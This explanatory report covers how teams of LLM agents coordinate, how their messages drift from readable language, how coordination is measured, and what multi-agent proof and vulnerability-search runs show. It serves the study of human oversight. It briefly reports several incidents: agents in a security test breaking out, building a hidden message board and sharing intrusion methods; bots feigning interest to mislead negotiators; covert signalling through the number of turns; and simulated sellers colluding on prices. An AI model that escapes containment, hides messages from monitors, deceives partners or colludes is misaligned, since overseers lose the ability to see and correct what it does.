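# Getting AI agents to coordinate usefully while people can still read their messages

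## What emergent coordination is and why readable messages matter

Emergent coordination occurs when several agents, whether people or programs, fit their actions together in ways that no designer specified and no single agent's behaviour explains. In artificial intelligence, much of the current interest is in groups of LLM agents, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that act over many steps with tools, memory and messages. Developers now use teams of these agents on software and design projects, where the agents write to one another as well as to their users. Over time, such groups can develop divisions of labour, conventions and shorthand that nobody gave them. Some of these habits make the group better at its task, but some also make its messages hard for people to follow. This matters because the messages are among the best evidence people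 have of what the group is doing.

### Coordination that nobody scripted

A convention is a shared way of acting or speaking that holds because each agent expects the others to follow it. For example, people greet each other by shaking hands in some places and by bowing in others. Either greeting works as long as both people expect the same one, and no authority had to issue a rule.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether LLM agents would arrive at a convention by themselves. They ran groups of 24 agents and drew two at random for each encounter. Each of the two picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents could use only a record of their own last five encounters. The instructions never mentioned a wider population, and agents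 earned no points for agreement across the group. The groups still settled on a single letter, in three of the four models by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also settled on a single letter.

The experimenters set the rules, the list and the scoring, but not the outcome. In a scripted team, by contrast, a developer tells one agent to plan, another to write code and another to test it, and fixes the form of the messages between them. That team also coordinates, but anyone can see how by reading the script. Many real systems will mix the two, and researchers draw the line in different places. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), which defends the letter experiment, says that the field commonly speaks of emergence even where agents earn an explicit reward for universal agreement. It adds that the hypothesis, strictly stated,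 is that global coordination results from purely local incentives.

The criticism behind that exchange was that the models might only be reproducing descriptions of a well-known game from their training text. This has some merit, because a model could have learnt from that text that groups in such games converge. It is harder to explain in this way why the groups favoured some letters over others, even where single agents had shown no preference at the start.

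Agreement is only one form of coordination. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a guessing game in which each group member proposes a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The group is told only whether the sum is too high or too low. If everyone reacts the same way, the sum swings from one side of the target to the other. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into different, complementary roles. Riedl describes such groups as having synergy, which means that several agents jointly carry information about an outcome that none carries alone. For example, with two players and a target of 100, whether a guess of 30 is good depends on the other guess.

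### Agents that invent a language and agents that start with one

Much of what researchers know about invented languages comes from agents trained from scratch. These are small neural networks that begin with no language and learn to signal only because signalling earns reward. As Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in their review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the symbols have no meaning or rules of use when training begins. At first, the networks send symbols more or less at random. When the joint task happens to succeed, training makes the choices that led to success more likely, and over many rounds particular symbols become associated with particular situations. In one system they describe, the "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 stood for food, 2250 for baked food and 5211 for pizza.

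People can sometimes decode an invented language of this kind, and designers can make that easier. In *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (2026), 张 reported that agents at the Free University of Brussels and the University of Namur built shared vocabularies on 37 datasets, from the chemistry of wine to NASA's exoplanet records. The researchers wanted agents to invent words because human words poorly describe much of what a laser scanner or chemical sensor picks up. Each invented word corresponds to a typical pattern in the data, so a person can look up what it stands for. This is an example of grounding, which means tying a message to something a person can check, such as an observation, an example or a sentence of human language.

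LLM agents, by contrast, have learned from vast amounts of human text before they ever meet another agent. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the key distinction between the two lines of research. LLM agents' messages are therefore readable from the start without extra training, but they may not stay that way. A message only has to work for its recipient, and two agents with a shared history can use abbreviations that mean nothing to a newcomer. Language drift is the gradual departure of agents' messages from ordinary human language as the agents communicate or train on a task.

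*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM agents under pressure to be efficient developed languages that people could not understand. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models interacted over 16 days of simulated society. In some of the simulated worlds, up to half of all messages were indecipherable.

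Applying findings about networks trained from scratch to LLM agents, or the reverse, requires an argument. Networks trained from scratch show what reward does when agents start without a language. An LLM agent already has a strong tendency to write in English or another human language, and the pressure of the task has to overcome that tendency before its messages drift from human language.

### The referential game

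A referential game is a simple test for both kinds. A sender describes one item, and a receiver must pick it out from several. Suppose the items are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The sender learns that the blue square is the target and sends a message. The receiver sees the same four items in a random order, with the target unmarked, and points to one. If it points to the blue square, both agents score. A receiver that ignored the message would be right a quarter of the time, so a success rate well above that suggests that the message carries information.

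Suppose a message has two positions, each holding the letter A or B. That makes four messages for four items, which can be paired without ambiguity in 24 ways. In eight of these, one position stands for colour and the other for shape, which is the pattern a person trying to crack the code would look for first. In the other sixteen, at least one position tracks only the combination of colour and shape, not either one by itself. All 24 earn a perfect score, so the score gives the agents no reason to prefer the first eight.

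Lazaridou and Baroni argue that agents develop a code just good enough for the task, and that hoping for more is "wishful thinking". Their example is a game in which networks told apart pairs of photographs of objects from about 500 categories. When other researchers gave agents trained in this way patches of random visual noise instead, the agents communicated nearly as well as before. They were probably using their symbols to compare shallow features of the two images rather than to name objects such as dogs and cars. Comparing brightness, for instance, might take as few as two symbols.

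LLM agents can play the same game. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), they played it with artificial languages that had no internal structure at first. The languages developed enough structure for two agents to communicate successfully.

### Three reasons to want readable messages

A message is readable if a person can work out its meaning without having taken part in the earlier exchanges. The natural way to test this is to give the messages to an outside reader, either a person or a model, without explaining the agents' private conventions. In Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), members of the GlossoGen team give three reasons why it matters whether such a reader can understand the messages.

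One reason readable messages matter is that they help people monitor the agents. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In a team, the messages are a large part of that evidence, and collusion or cheating is harder to detect without them. Schmidt Sciences cites a recent incident in which a team of OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that should have stayed inside a closed environment. The agents set up a hidden message board, shared ways of breaking in, and developed shorthand and conventions as they went. Overseers can't simply rely on other kinds of evidence instead, because several of the properties that make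 AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Another reason is that people often want to know how a team of agents reached its result. A readable record can show which agent supplied a figure, which agents relied on it and where a mistake came in.

The GlossoGen researchers also want a person to be able to take an agent's place when necessary. This is probably the most demanding of the three. An investigator may be able to wait a week for a translation, but someone who takes over halfway through a job has to understand what the agents have already said to each other and write messages that the remaining agents will understand.

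### Readable and faithful

For any of this to work, messages must be faithful as well as readable. A message is faithful if its apparent meaning is the information the receiver acts on, and a message can have either property without the other. The numbers for pizza were faithful once someone had worked out what they stood for, but an outsider could not have read them without that explanation. Messages that are readable but not faithful are more dangerous. Lazaridou and Baroni report studies in which agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a conversation, whatever the messages contained. If those messages had been in fluent English, a monitor could have read every word and still missed the information being passed.

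The explanations that Schmidt Sciences hopes to draw from agents' messages depend on those messages being both readable and faithful. A readable but unfaithful message is harder to detect than an unreadable one, because it gives a false account with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Facebook's negotiation bots

The best-known case of drift predates LLM agents. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI research laboratory trained small neural networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The full set of items was worth ten points to each side, but each side had its own private values for the individual items, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learnt to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. This made them fluent but too ready to compromise, so the researchers had them practise against another bot, with the points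 from the deal as the reward.

When both bots learnt from this practice, their messages drifted away from normal English. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) printed a sample in which one bot's bid began "balls have zero to me to me to me". "There was no reward to sticking to English language," explained Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, in an interview reproduced by the fact-checking site Snopes. He compared the result to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

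The researchers changed the training so that only one bot learned, while its partner remained a fixed imitator of people. After every four updates for reward, they made one update on the human dialogues. Facebook said the purpose was to stop the program from developing its own language. The retrained bot averaged 7.1 points against the imitation bot's 4.2, whereas two imitation bots negotiating with each other had scored about 5.5 each. It predicted people's actual wording slightly less well than the imitation bot did, though Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Against human partners, it averaged 4.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the imitation bot, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal.

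Some of the trained bots also feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession. Such a bid is false, even though it is readable and, if the partner takes it at face value, faithful. Plain English lets a person spot the trick but doesn't prevent the bots from using it.

The Facebook team had stopped some experiments because it wanted bots that could talk to people. Newspapers that summer reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm, but Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and the project was still running.

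### The design question

If the team had wanted two bots that only ever traded with each other, the drift might not have counted as a fault. But most people who build teams of agents want the agents to find good ways of working together, including ways the builders did not think of, and also want to be able to read the agents' messages. Forbidding every convention may remove what makes the team useful. Rewarding results alone may make the messages harder to read, as it did in 2017. The question is how much of each a designer can have, and what they must give up to get it.

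A designer first has to measure whether the agents coordinate at all and whether it helps, organise the team without scripting it, and steer what it coordinates on. The designer then has to predict when the messages will stop being readable, choose the channel that carries them, train the agents to keep them readable, test whether they mean what they appear to mean, and repair them when they no longer do.

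## Measuring whether agents coordinate and whether it helps

Suppose 45 agents search the same software for security flaws and find 200 between them. The total doesn't show whether they worked as a team or ran 45 separate searches at the same time. Even proof that they worked as a team wouldn't show that teamwork improved the search, because agents can fit their actions together without getting any closer to their goal.

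### A game without messages

Riedl's guessing game is convenient for looking for coordination because the agents can't talk. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group's numbers must add up to a hidden target. An agent sees only its own past guesses and the feedback on the total, and it doesn't know how many other agents there are.

On the project's website, Riedl gives the example of ten agents and a target of 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. One solution is for five agents to guess 5 and five to guess 6, but the agents can't discuss who should guess which.

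Agents that react to the same feedback will tend to change their behavior together even if they aren't coordinating. For example, ten thermostats in one building all switch the heating on when the weather turns cold. A useful measure of coordination has to distinguish these shared reactions from actions that complement one another.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Riedl's measures count information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. For example, if totals always alternate between too high and too low, this round's result gives one bit of information about the next. If the two results are unrelated, it gives zero.

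Now take two agents, A and B, and some future outcome. Riedl splits the information that their current guesses carry about that outcome into four parts:

joint information = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Unique information is available from only one of the two agents, redundant information from either agent alone, and synergistic information only from both agents together.

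Researchers can measure three quantities from the data: how much information A carries when taken alone, how much B carries when taken alone, and how much they carry together. Three quantities can't determine four unknown parts, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them. A common choice sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that several definitions exist and that none is best for every purpose.

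The choice of method affects how much synergy is measured. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two independent random bits are both 1. Together the bits carry 0.81 bits of information about the alarm, and each alone carries 0.31. Under the smaller-amount rule, the redundant part is 0.31, which leaves 0.50 for synergy. Riedl and Rosas apply a different method to the same alarm and get a synergy of 0.31. Both methods detect synergy, but their figures are not comparable.

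The smaller-amount rule gives high estimates of synergy, at least in this simple two-agent split. The individual and joint amounts are fixed, so a higher estimate of redundancy also raises the estimate of synergy. This conflicts with Riedl's reason for using the rule in one robustness check, which is that it gives conservative estimates of synergy.

The number of parts grows so fast that the full split becomes impractical at about six agents. For groups of ten, Riedl used three shortcuts: a test on pairs, a score for the whole group and a test on triplets. The pair test applies the four-way split to each of the 45 possible pairs, measures the synergy in the information that the two agents' current guesses carry about their next guesses, and takes the median. It can't detect a pattern that only appears across three or more agents.

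### A score for the whole group

The whole-group score needs a signal that describes the group. Riedl used the group's error, meaning the distance between the total and the target. For each agent, he used the distance between its guess and an equal share of the target. With ten agents and a target of 55, an equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 8 counts as +2.5. The score is then:

score = (information the group signal carries about its own next value) − (the sum, over all agents, of the information each one's guess carries about that next value)

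*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this score, illustrates the theory with an example that can be worked by hand. In a two-agent version, A and B each hold a random bit. The group signal is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the signal persists from round to round while the bits keep changing. After a round in which the bits differ, the next round is equally likely to be A = 1 and B = 0, or A = 0 and B = 1.

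The signal's current value determines its value in the next round, so it provides one bit of information about that value. A's value alone provides no information about the next signal, because B is equally likely to match A or differ from it, and the same is true of B's value alone. The score is therefore 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

If both agents copy the signal, which again persists, A and B each carry the same one bit about the signal's future that the signal itself carries. The score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 because it subtracts that bit once for each agent. With ten copying agents, it would be −9.

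### Why a negative score doesn't rule out synergy

A negative score doesn't mean that synergy is absent, even though the copying pair has none. Suppose each agent holds three bits, two shared with the other agent and one private. The group signal consists of the two shared bits plus the exclusive-or of the private ones, and all three parts persist. The exclusive-or is synergistic because neither agent alone carries information about it. The signal carries three bits about its own future and each agent carries two bits about that future, so the score is 3 − (2 + 2) = −1 despite the synergy.

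| Pair of agents | Signal about its own future | A alone | B alone | Score | Actual synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both copy the signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two shared bits plus exclusive-or | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The group signal depends only on the agents' states, so it can't carry more information about the future than the agents carry jointly. For two agents, this joint amount includes the redundant information once, while the sum of their individual amounts includes it twice. Subtracting the sum from the joint amount leaves synergy minus redundancy, which is the most the score can be. A score above zero therefore requires some synergy, while Rosas and colleagues call a score below zero "inconclusive".

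This matters for real groups, whose members usually have much in common. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) found that ten simulated birds circling in a rigid flock scored −1.39 on average, while ten real fish swimming in a school scored −0.01. They then added back the information shared by all ten members, which the original score had subtracted nine times too many. The flock's score rose to 0.66 and the school's to 0.98. Applied to the table above, the same correction gives 1, 0 and 1, which matches the actual synergy in every row. Outside such toy cases, the correction depends on how redundancy is defined, and Sas and colleagues used the smaller-amount rule. A score that is positive only after the correction is therefore weaker evidence than one that was positive without it.

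Positive scores can also mislead. Riedl and Rosas warn that if the individual amounts are all close to zero, a positive score may reflect only how predictable the group signal is. The signal is very predictable when, for example, a group keeps alternating between guessing too high and too low. Riedl's games were also short, so he sorted each agent's guesses, and the group's error, into just a high half and a low half. The rule that a positive score requires synergy holds only when the signal depends on the same data as the individual amounts. It doesn't strictly apply here, because the error depends on details of the guesses that this sorting discards.

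### Shuffling the record

Short records also inflate estimates of information, because chance patterns look real when there are few rounds. Riedl therefore compared each game with shuffled copies of itself. If the shuffled copies score as high as the original, the patterns that shuffling destroyed weren't needed to explain the score.

One test makes copies of the original record and shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round. If A guessed 12 and B guessed 3, a copy may give 3 to A and 12 to B. Each round's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role. If the original scores clearly higher than the copies, the score depends on which agent made each guess, not only on the mix of guesses.

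The other test shuffles time, and Riedl describes two forms of it. The first shifts the agents' records relative to one another. An agent that alternates between 4 and 7 still does so in the shifted copy, but no longer in step with the rest. This rules out the agents' separate habits as the whole explanation. The second form, which Riedl used for the bias-corrected results, cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and rearranges the blocks in the same way for all agents. This rules out scores that would have appeared in any block order, because they come from the overall mix of guesses or from chance in a short record. It doesn't rule out separate habits, because rearranging the blocks breaks those up too. To account for them, Riedl removed each agent's steady trend over time. In a further check, he subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that each search for the number alone by repeatedly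 halving the range.

Riedl's triplet test measures how much information three agents' guesses jointly carry about the group's next error, then subtracts the information carried by the best pair. For instance, if three bits were random but their exclusive-or persisted to the next step, no pair would help predict it, while all three together would provide one full bit. A remainder near zero means that the best pair carries nearly all the information the three guesses carry together.

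### Three prompts

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to see how hard the task was. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, he ran 200 games with groups of ten under each of three prompts.

The plain prompt told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range and follow the group's feedback. The persona prompt added a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The last prompt kept the persona and also told agents to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might have taken, then adjust to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think. Its instruction to complement the group is quite direct, but the agents still have to work out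 who does what. Because this prompt was never tested without a persona, the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about others from the effect of combining it with a persona.

On the whole-group score, only about 3.5% of individual games gave a significant result, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But the combined result across games was highly significant under every prompt, and the scores stayed above zero after Riedl corrected for bias and steady trends. That evidence was strongest for the plain prompt and weakest for theory of mind (p = 0.02). Theory of mind was also lowest on the pair test, with 18% of groups showing significant synergy, compared with 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups.

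In the triplet test, by contrast, three agents' guesses carried information about the group's next error only under the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Under the other two prompts, the amount of information was close to zero. Pairs of agents accounted for nearly all of the information, so it did not reflect elaborate three-way coordination. Riedl also found lasting differences between agents, with some tending to guess high and others low. These differences appeared in more groups with personas than without, and in still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. Some agents also adjusted their guesses faster than others, which could look like a division of roles, but differences remained after Riedl allowed for that.

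The plain groups had plenty of synergy, but little of it concerned the goal. The theory-of-mind groups had less synergy on these measures but much better alignment. Measuring synergy alone would have led to picking the wrong groups as the best coordinated.

When Riedl repeated the pair test with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two, the prompts ranked in opposite orders under two defensible corrections. With steady trends removed, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). With the simulated lone searchers as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl regards the lone searchers as the stricter comparison, which seems reasonable because they simulate the game without coordination. The evidence that these groups contain some synergy is much better than the evidence about which prompt produces more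 of it.

### Did the structure improve results?

Steering changed how the GPT-4.1 groups were organised, but their success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

Riedl ran another 100 games per prompt with each of four other models. The table shows the share of games won and the share of groups in which agents differed from one another in a lasting way.

| Model | Won: plain | Won: persona | Won: theory of mind | Distinct agents: plain | Distinct agents: persona | Distinct agents: theory of mind |
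|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, agents were usually distinct, yet groups lost nearly every game, mostly by swinging between too high and too low. Differences between teammates don't help unless they complement each other. For Gemini and Qwen3, the persona prompt had a higher success rate than the theory-of-mind prompt, so asking agents to think about each other had no obvious extra benefit.

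Qwen3 also had its own problem. An agent that had seen 8 come out too low and 9 too high would conclude that no whole number could be right. It either overlooked the possibility that the other agents had changed their guesses, or considered it and could not decide how to respond. Some agents kept repeating the same reasoning until Riedl instructed them to repeat their last guess after reconsidering more than once. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

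Riedl then looked for a link between structure and success across the GPT-4.1 games. Losing groups play for longer and have more time to develop patterns, so a simple comparison could make synergy look harmful. He therefore measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds only, and adjusted for the 23% of games that had ended by then. Neither predicted success alone, but the two together did (p = 0.014). The more a group had of one, the more it appeared to gain from the other. This fits the idea that a good team needs a shared aim and different contributions towards it. The result is a correlation, because Riedl assigned prompts at random but not levels of synergy. A separate analysis of how much the theory-of-mind prompt helped by increasing synergy found a small positive effect that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

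None of this shows that a team does better than one agent, and Riedl says explicitly that the study doesn't try to show that. The game would be poorly suited to testing it, because the difficulty comes from splitting the guess among ten agents who can't talk. A single agent guessing the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time.

### Forty-five agents with a forum

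A practical task gives better evidence of whether coordination is worthwhile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using agents to find security vulnerabilities in open-source software.

In one arrangement, 45 agents received the same prompt and searched 15 projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which submissions were valid and new. In the other arrangement, the researchers assigned each agent a section of code, and the agents worked independently. Both arrangements used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model.

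The forum group found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for the independent agents. It also used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 27 million compared with 6.5 million. The forum group therefore used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability and the independent agents about 310,000, which looks like a threefold advantage for the forum.

Most of that advantage may come from where the agents looked. The researchers told the independent agents to stay in each project's core directories but let the forum group search anywhere, and about half of the forum group's findings were outside the core. Anthropic judges the two methods to be comparable in tokens per finding when only core vulnerabilities are counted. On the rounded figures, the forum group still used somewhat fewer tokens, roughly 200,000 per core vulnerability, even including all the tokens it used searching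 elsewhere. But with only one total for each method, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The two sets of findings had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That is a fair description of the forum group's list, since the independent agents had missed nearly all of it. It is less true of the independent agents' list, since the forum group had also found 12 of their 21. The forum group missed the other nine despite having four times the budget and complete freedom to search, so someone who wanted to find as many vulnerabilities as possible would have reason to use both methods.

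The forum agents behaved like a team in some respects, building tools for themselves and coming to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The comparison can't show that the forum was responsible for the results so far, because the forum group could also choose where to search, reviewed its own work and ran for longer. A cleaner test would give another 45 agents the same prompt, freedom and budget, but no forum, and count each distinct vulnerability once.

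Such a test might well favour the forum, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Forty-five agents without a forum could waste much of their effort searching the same places. Results also depend on the model. A forum group running on Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, found only 41 vulnerabilities.

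### When agents depend on one another

If one agent misses a vulnerability, the others can carry on, but in most team projects one member's failure is more likely to hold up the rest. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. The researchers tracked the share of proposed code changes that made it into the common version and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

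Judging coordination required both the acceptance rate and the amount of shared work. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but each agent mostly kept to its own files, so the acceptance rate alone would have overstated their teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a substantial amount of shared work. The finished games were poor whichever model built them. Coordination that serves the agents' own instructions may also harm other people, as when Anthropic's simulated sellers jointly kept their prices high.

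Another of the company's experiments includes the single-agent comparison that Riedl's study leaves out. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four held favoured the worse option, while those favouring the better one were scattered among them. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups running on the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

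## Organising a team without scripting it

The groups that chose the worse job candidate needed a way to pool their facts. A designer could tell every agent to post its facts before anyone votes, appoint one agent to collect them, or keep a file that all four agents must read. Each option adds structure, so the agents have a little less to work out for themselves. Riedl's instruction to complement the group added very little structure, while a full script leaves the agents almost nothing to decide.

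Designers can impose roles, a hierarchy, a shared written record, and rules about when agents must read or speak. They can choose each of these separately, so a team can have precise goals but no roles, or a strict hierarchy but no shared record.

### Two proofs of one theorem

In 2026, two teams of agents, organised quite differently, each formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. To formalise it, the agents had to rewrite the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

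Anthropic published the first complete version in September. Dozens of agents had worked on it for 11 days. Earlier attempts failed because the agents at first made progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. An agent can work directly with only a limited amount of text, so on a long job it depends on notes and summaries. These can easily go out of date when thousands of pieces are unfinished.

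The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng designed with colleagues at Columbia University. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the platform divides the work. Every theorem is a separate entry that nobody can edit after an agent has posted it. An agent facing a hard theorem T can prove only that T follows from two simpler statements, A and B, and leave those unproved for now. Lean checks that step, and A and B become open tasks. Another agent can then prove A without opening the file for T. Once A and B both have proofs, the platform marks T as proved.

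Repeating this many times produces a graph that links each statement to the smaller ones it rests on. An agent that has lost track of the work can use the graph to find unproved pieces that are ready to work on. Prove2Me also keeps each proof in its own file, which prevents collisions. Chen and colleagues point out that when many agents edit the same files, their changes interfere with one another, and a single change can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it.

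The platform prescribed the form of the work and left most other decisions to the agents, including how to split theorems and which pieces to attempt. The agents also usually checked that a statement was true as written before trying to prove it. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, as when Peng told the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

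*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's direction. It had one lead agent and 999 helpers. The prompt told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The team had no other instructions about how to organise itself, though the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

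| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Shared record | Graph of statements on Prove2Me | Database and code repository |
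| Human direction | Occasional comments on priorities | None |
| Mathematical starting point | The final statement and public libraries | The final statement, public libraries, 59 intermediate statements, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |

The November team coordinated through general-purpose tools. Each agent had its own branch of the code repository and could ask to merge its work into the main version, where a grader checked it. Agents used a database to mark the tasks they had taken, leave notes for one another and record what they had completed. One reason Martin gives for choosing a database is that it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once. Hardware limits mattered too. In earlier trials with 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

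The November team had a newer model and started with material that the September team had lacked, so the table doesn't show that the purpose-built platform was unnecessary. The 47 lemmas came directly from the September proof. The list of intermediate statements probably helped even more, because it already divided the theorem into large pieces. Chen and colleagues warn that agents without a shared target tend to formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, so one agent's result is useless in another's proof. The November list and its definitions removed that danger for the main steps.

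The November team therefore had more freedom in how it worked but a more exact specification of what to produce. Specifying the output rather than the process seems sensible, because agents are poor at predicting how the work will go. On the morning of the September project's fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, which they finished that evening. A fixed schedule based on that estimate would have kept agents waiting or assigned them to the wrong work.

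### A record for agents and for people

Prove2Me requires agents to post a plain-language description with every theorem and a plain-language explanation with every proof. These help human readers and also make the platform's search work. Agents have instructions to search for an existing result before adding a new one. They benefit from clear descriptions themselves, because a vague one makes a theorem harder to find and reuse.

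The platform also limits how much a person has to read. A human organiser must confirm every statement in a small core made up of the goal, its definitions and the main milestones. To help someone who doesn't know Lean, a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, and the person compares the translation with that source. Agents can add thousands of smaller lemmas without human review, because those matter only if they help to prove something in the core.

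The agents' working language was much harder to understand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces passages of their reasoning, including "P1 ✓ ⇒ E1 ed.3 ✓ ⇒ P2 v6 ✓ PROVED". The labels were the agents' own names for entries on the platform. Three agents used the label N1 for the same theorem of Barry Mazur's within half a minute of one another, so the team shared at least some of this shorthand. The line is close to meaningless without a key, but a mathematician who had one could look up what each label meant, since every entry contained a formal statement.

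The same agents could write plainly when the reader was a person. Less than half an hour after the final step, a member of the human team asked whether the whole theorem was formalised. An agent planned a reply of no more than six lines without jargon, and the update explained that the platform's "Proved" status still awaited an independent check. However, Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they may not be typical of what the agents wrote. Anthropic also removed the agents' notes from the released proof because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, which leaves readers without a running explanation of the argument.

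### What a proof checker can replace

If an agent reports that it has proved a lemma, nobody has to take its word for it, because Lean checks the proof. A confused or dishonest message can waste other agents' time, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem. The result therefore depends much less on people being able to read the agents' messages.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes that the statements the proof relies on are true, so in principle it could approve two proofs that each assume the other's conclusion. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. Two outside checking programs also accepted the result, and one of them confirmed that the proof's final statement was the intended one.

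That last confirmation matters because a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of other machine-written mathematics that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their sources. Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case because its statement fits on one line and Lean's main library already contained a version for comparison, but the specification for a large piece of software is rarely that short.

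Agents also had to judge statements before there was any proof to check, and for this they relied on one another's reasoning. On the last day, one agent reviewed a lemma and judged it true. Another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Nobody had yet tried to prove the lemma, so the mistake wasted little work.

A correct result can still explain very little. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human project to formalise the theorem, praised the achievement but also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Claude listed other drawbacks in an assessment that Anthropic published. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300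 files. Working separately kept the agents from interfering with one another, but it also prevented sharing. The agents in Anthropic's game-building test similarly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files.

Overseers can check results instead of trusting the agents' messages about them. But a valid proof does not show what else the agents did while producing it, so overseers also need evidence of how the agents behaved. In the November run, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. One program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

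### When every user has a separate agent
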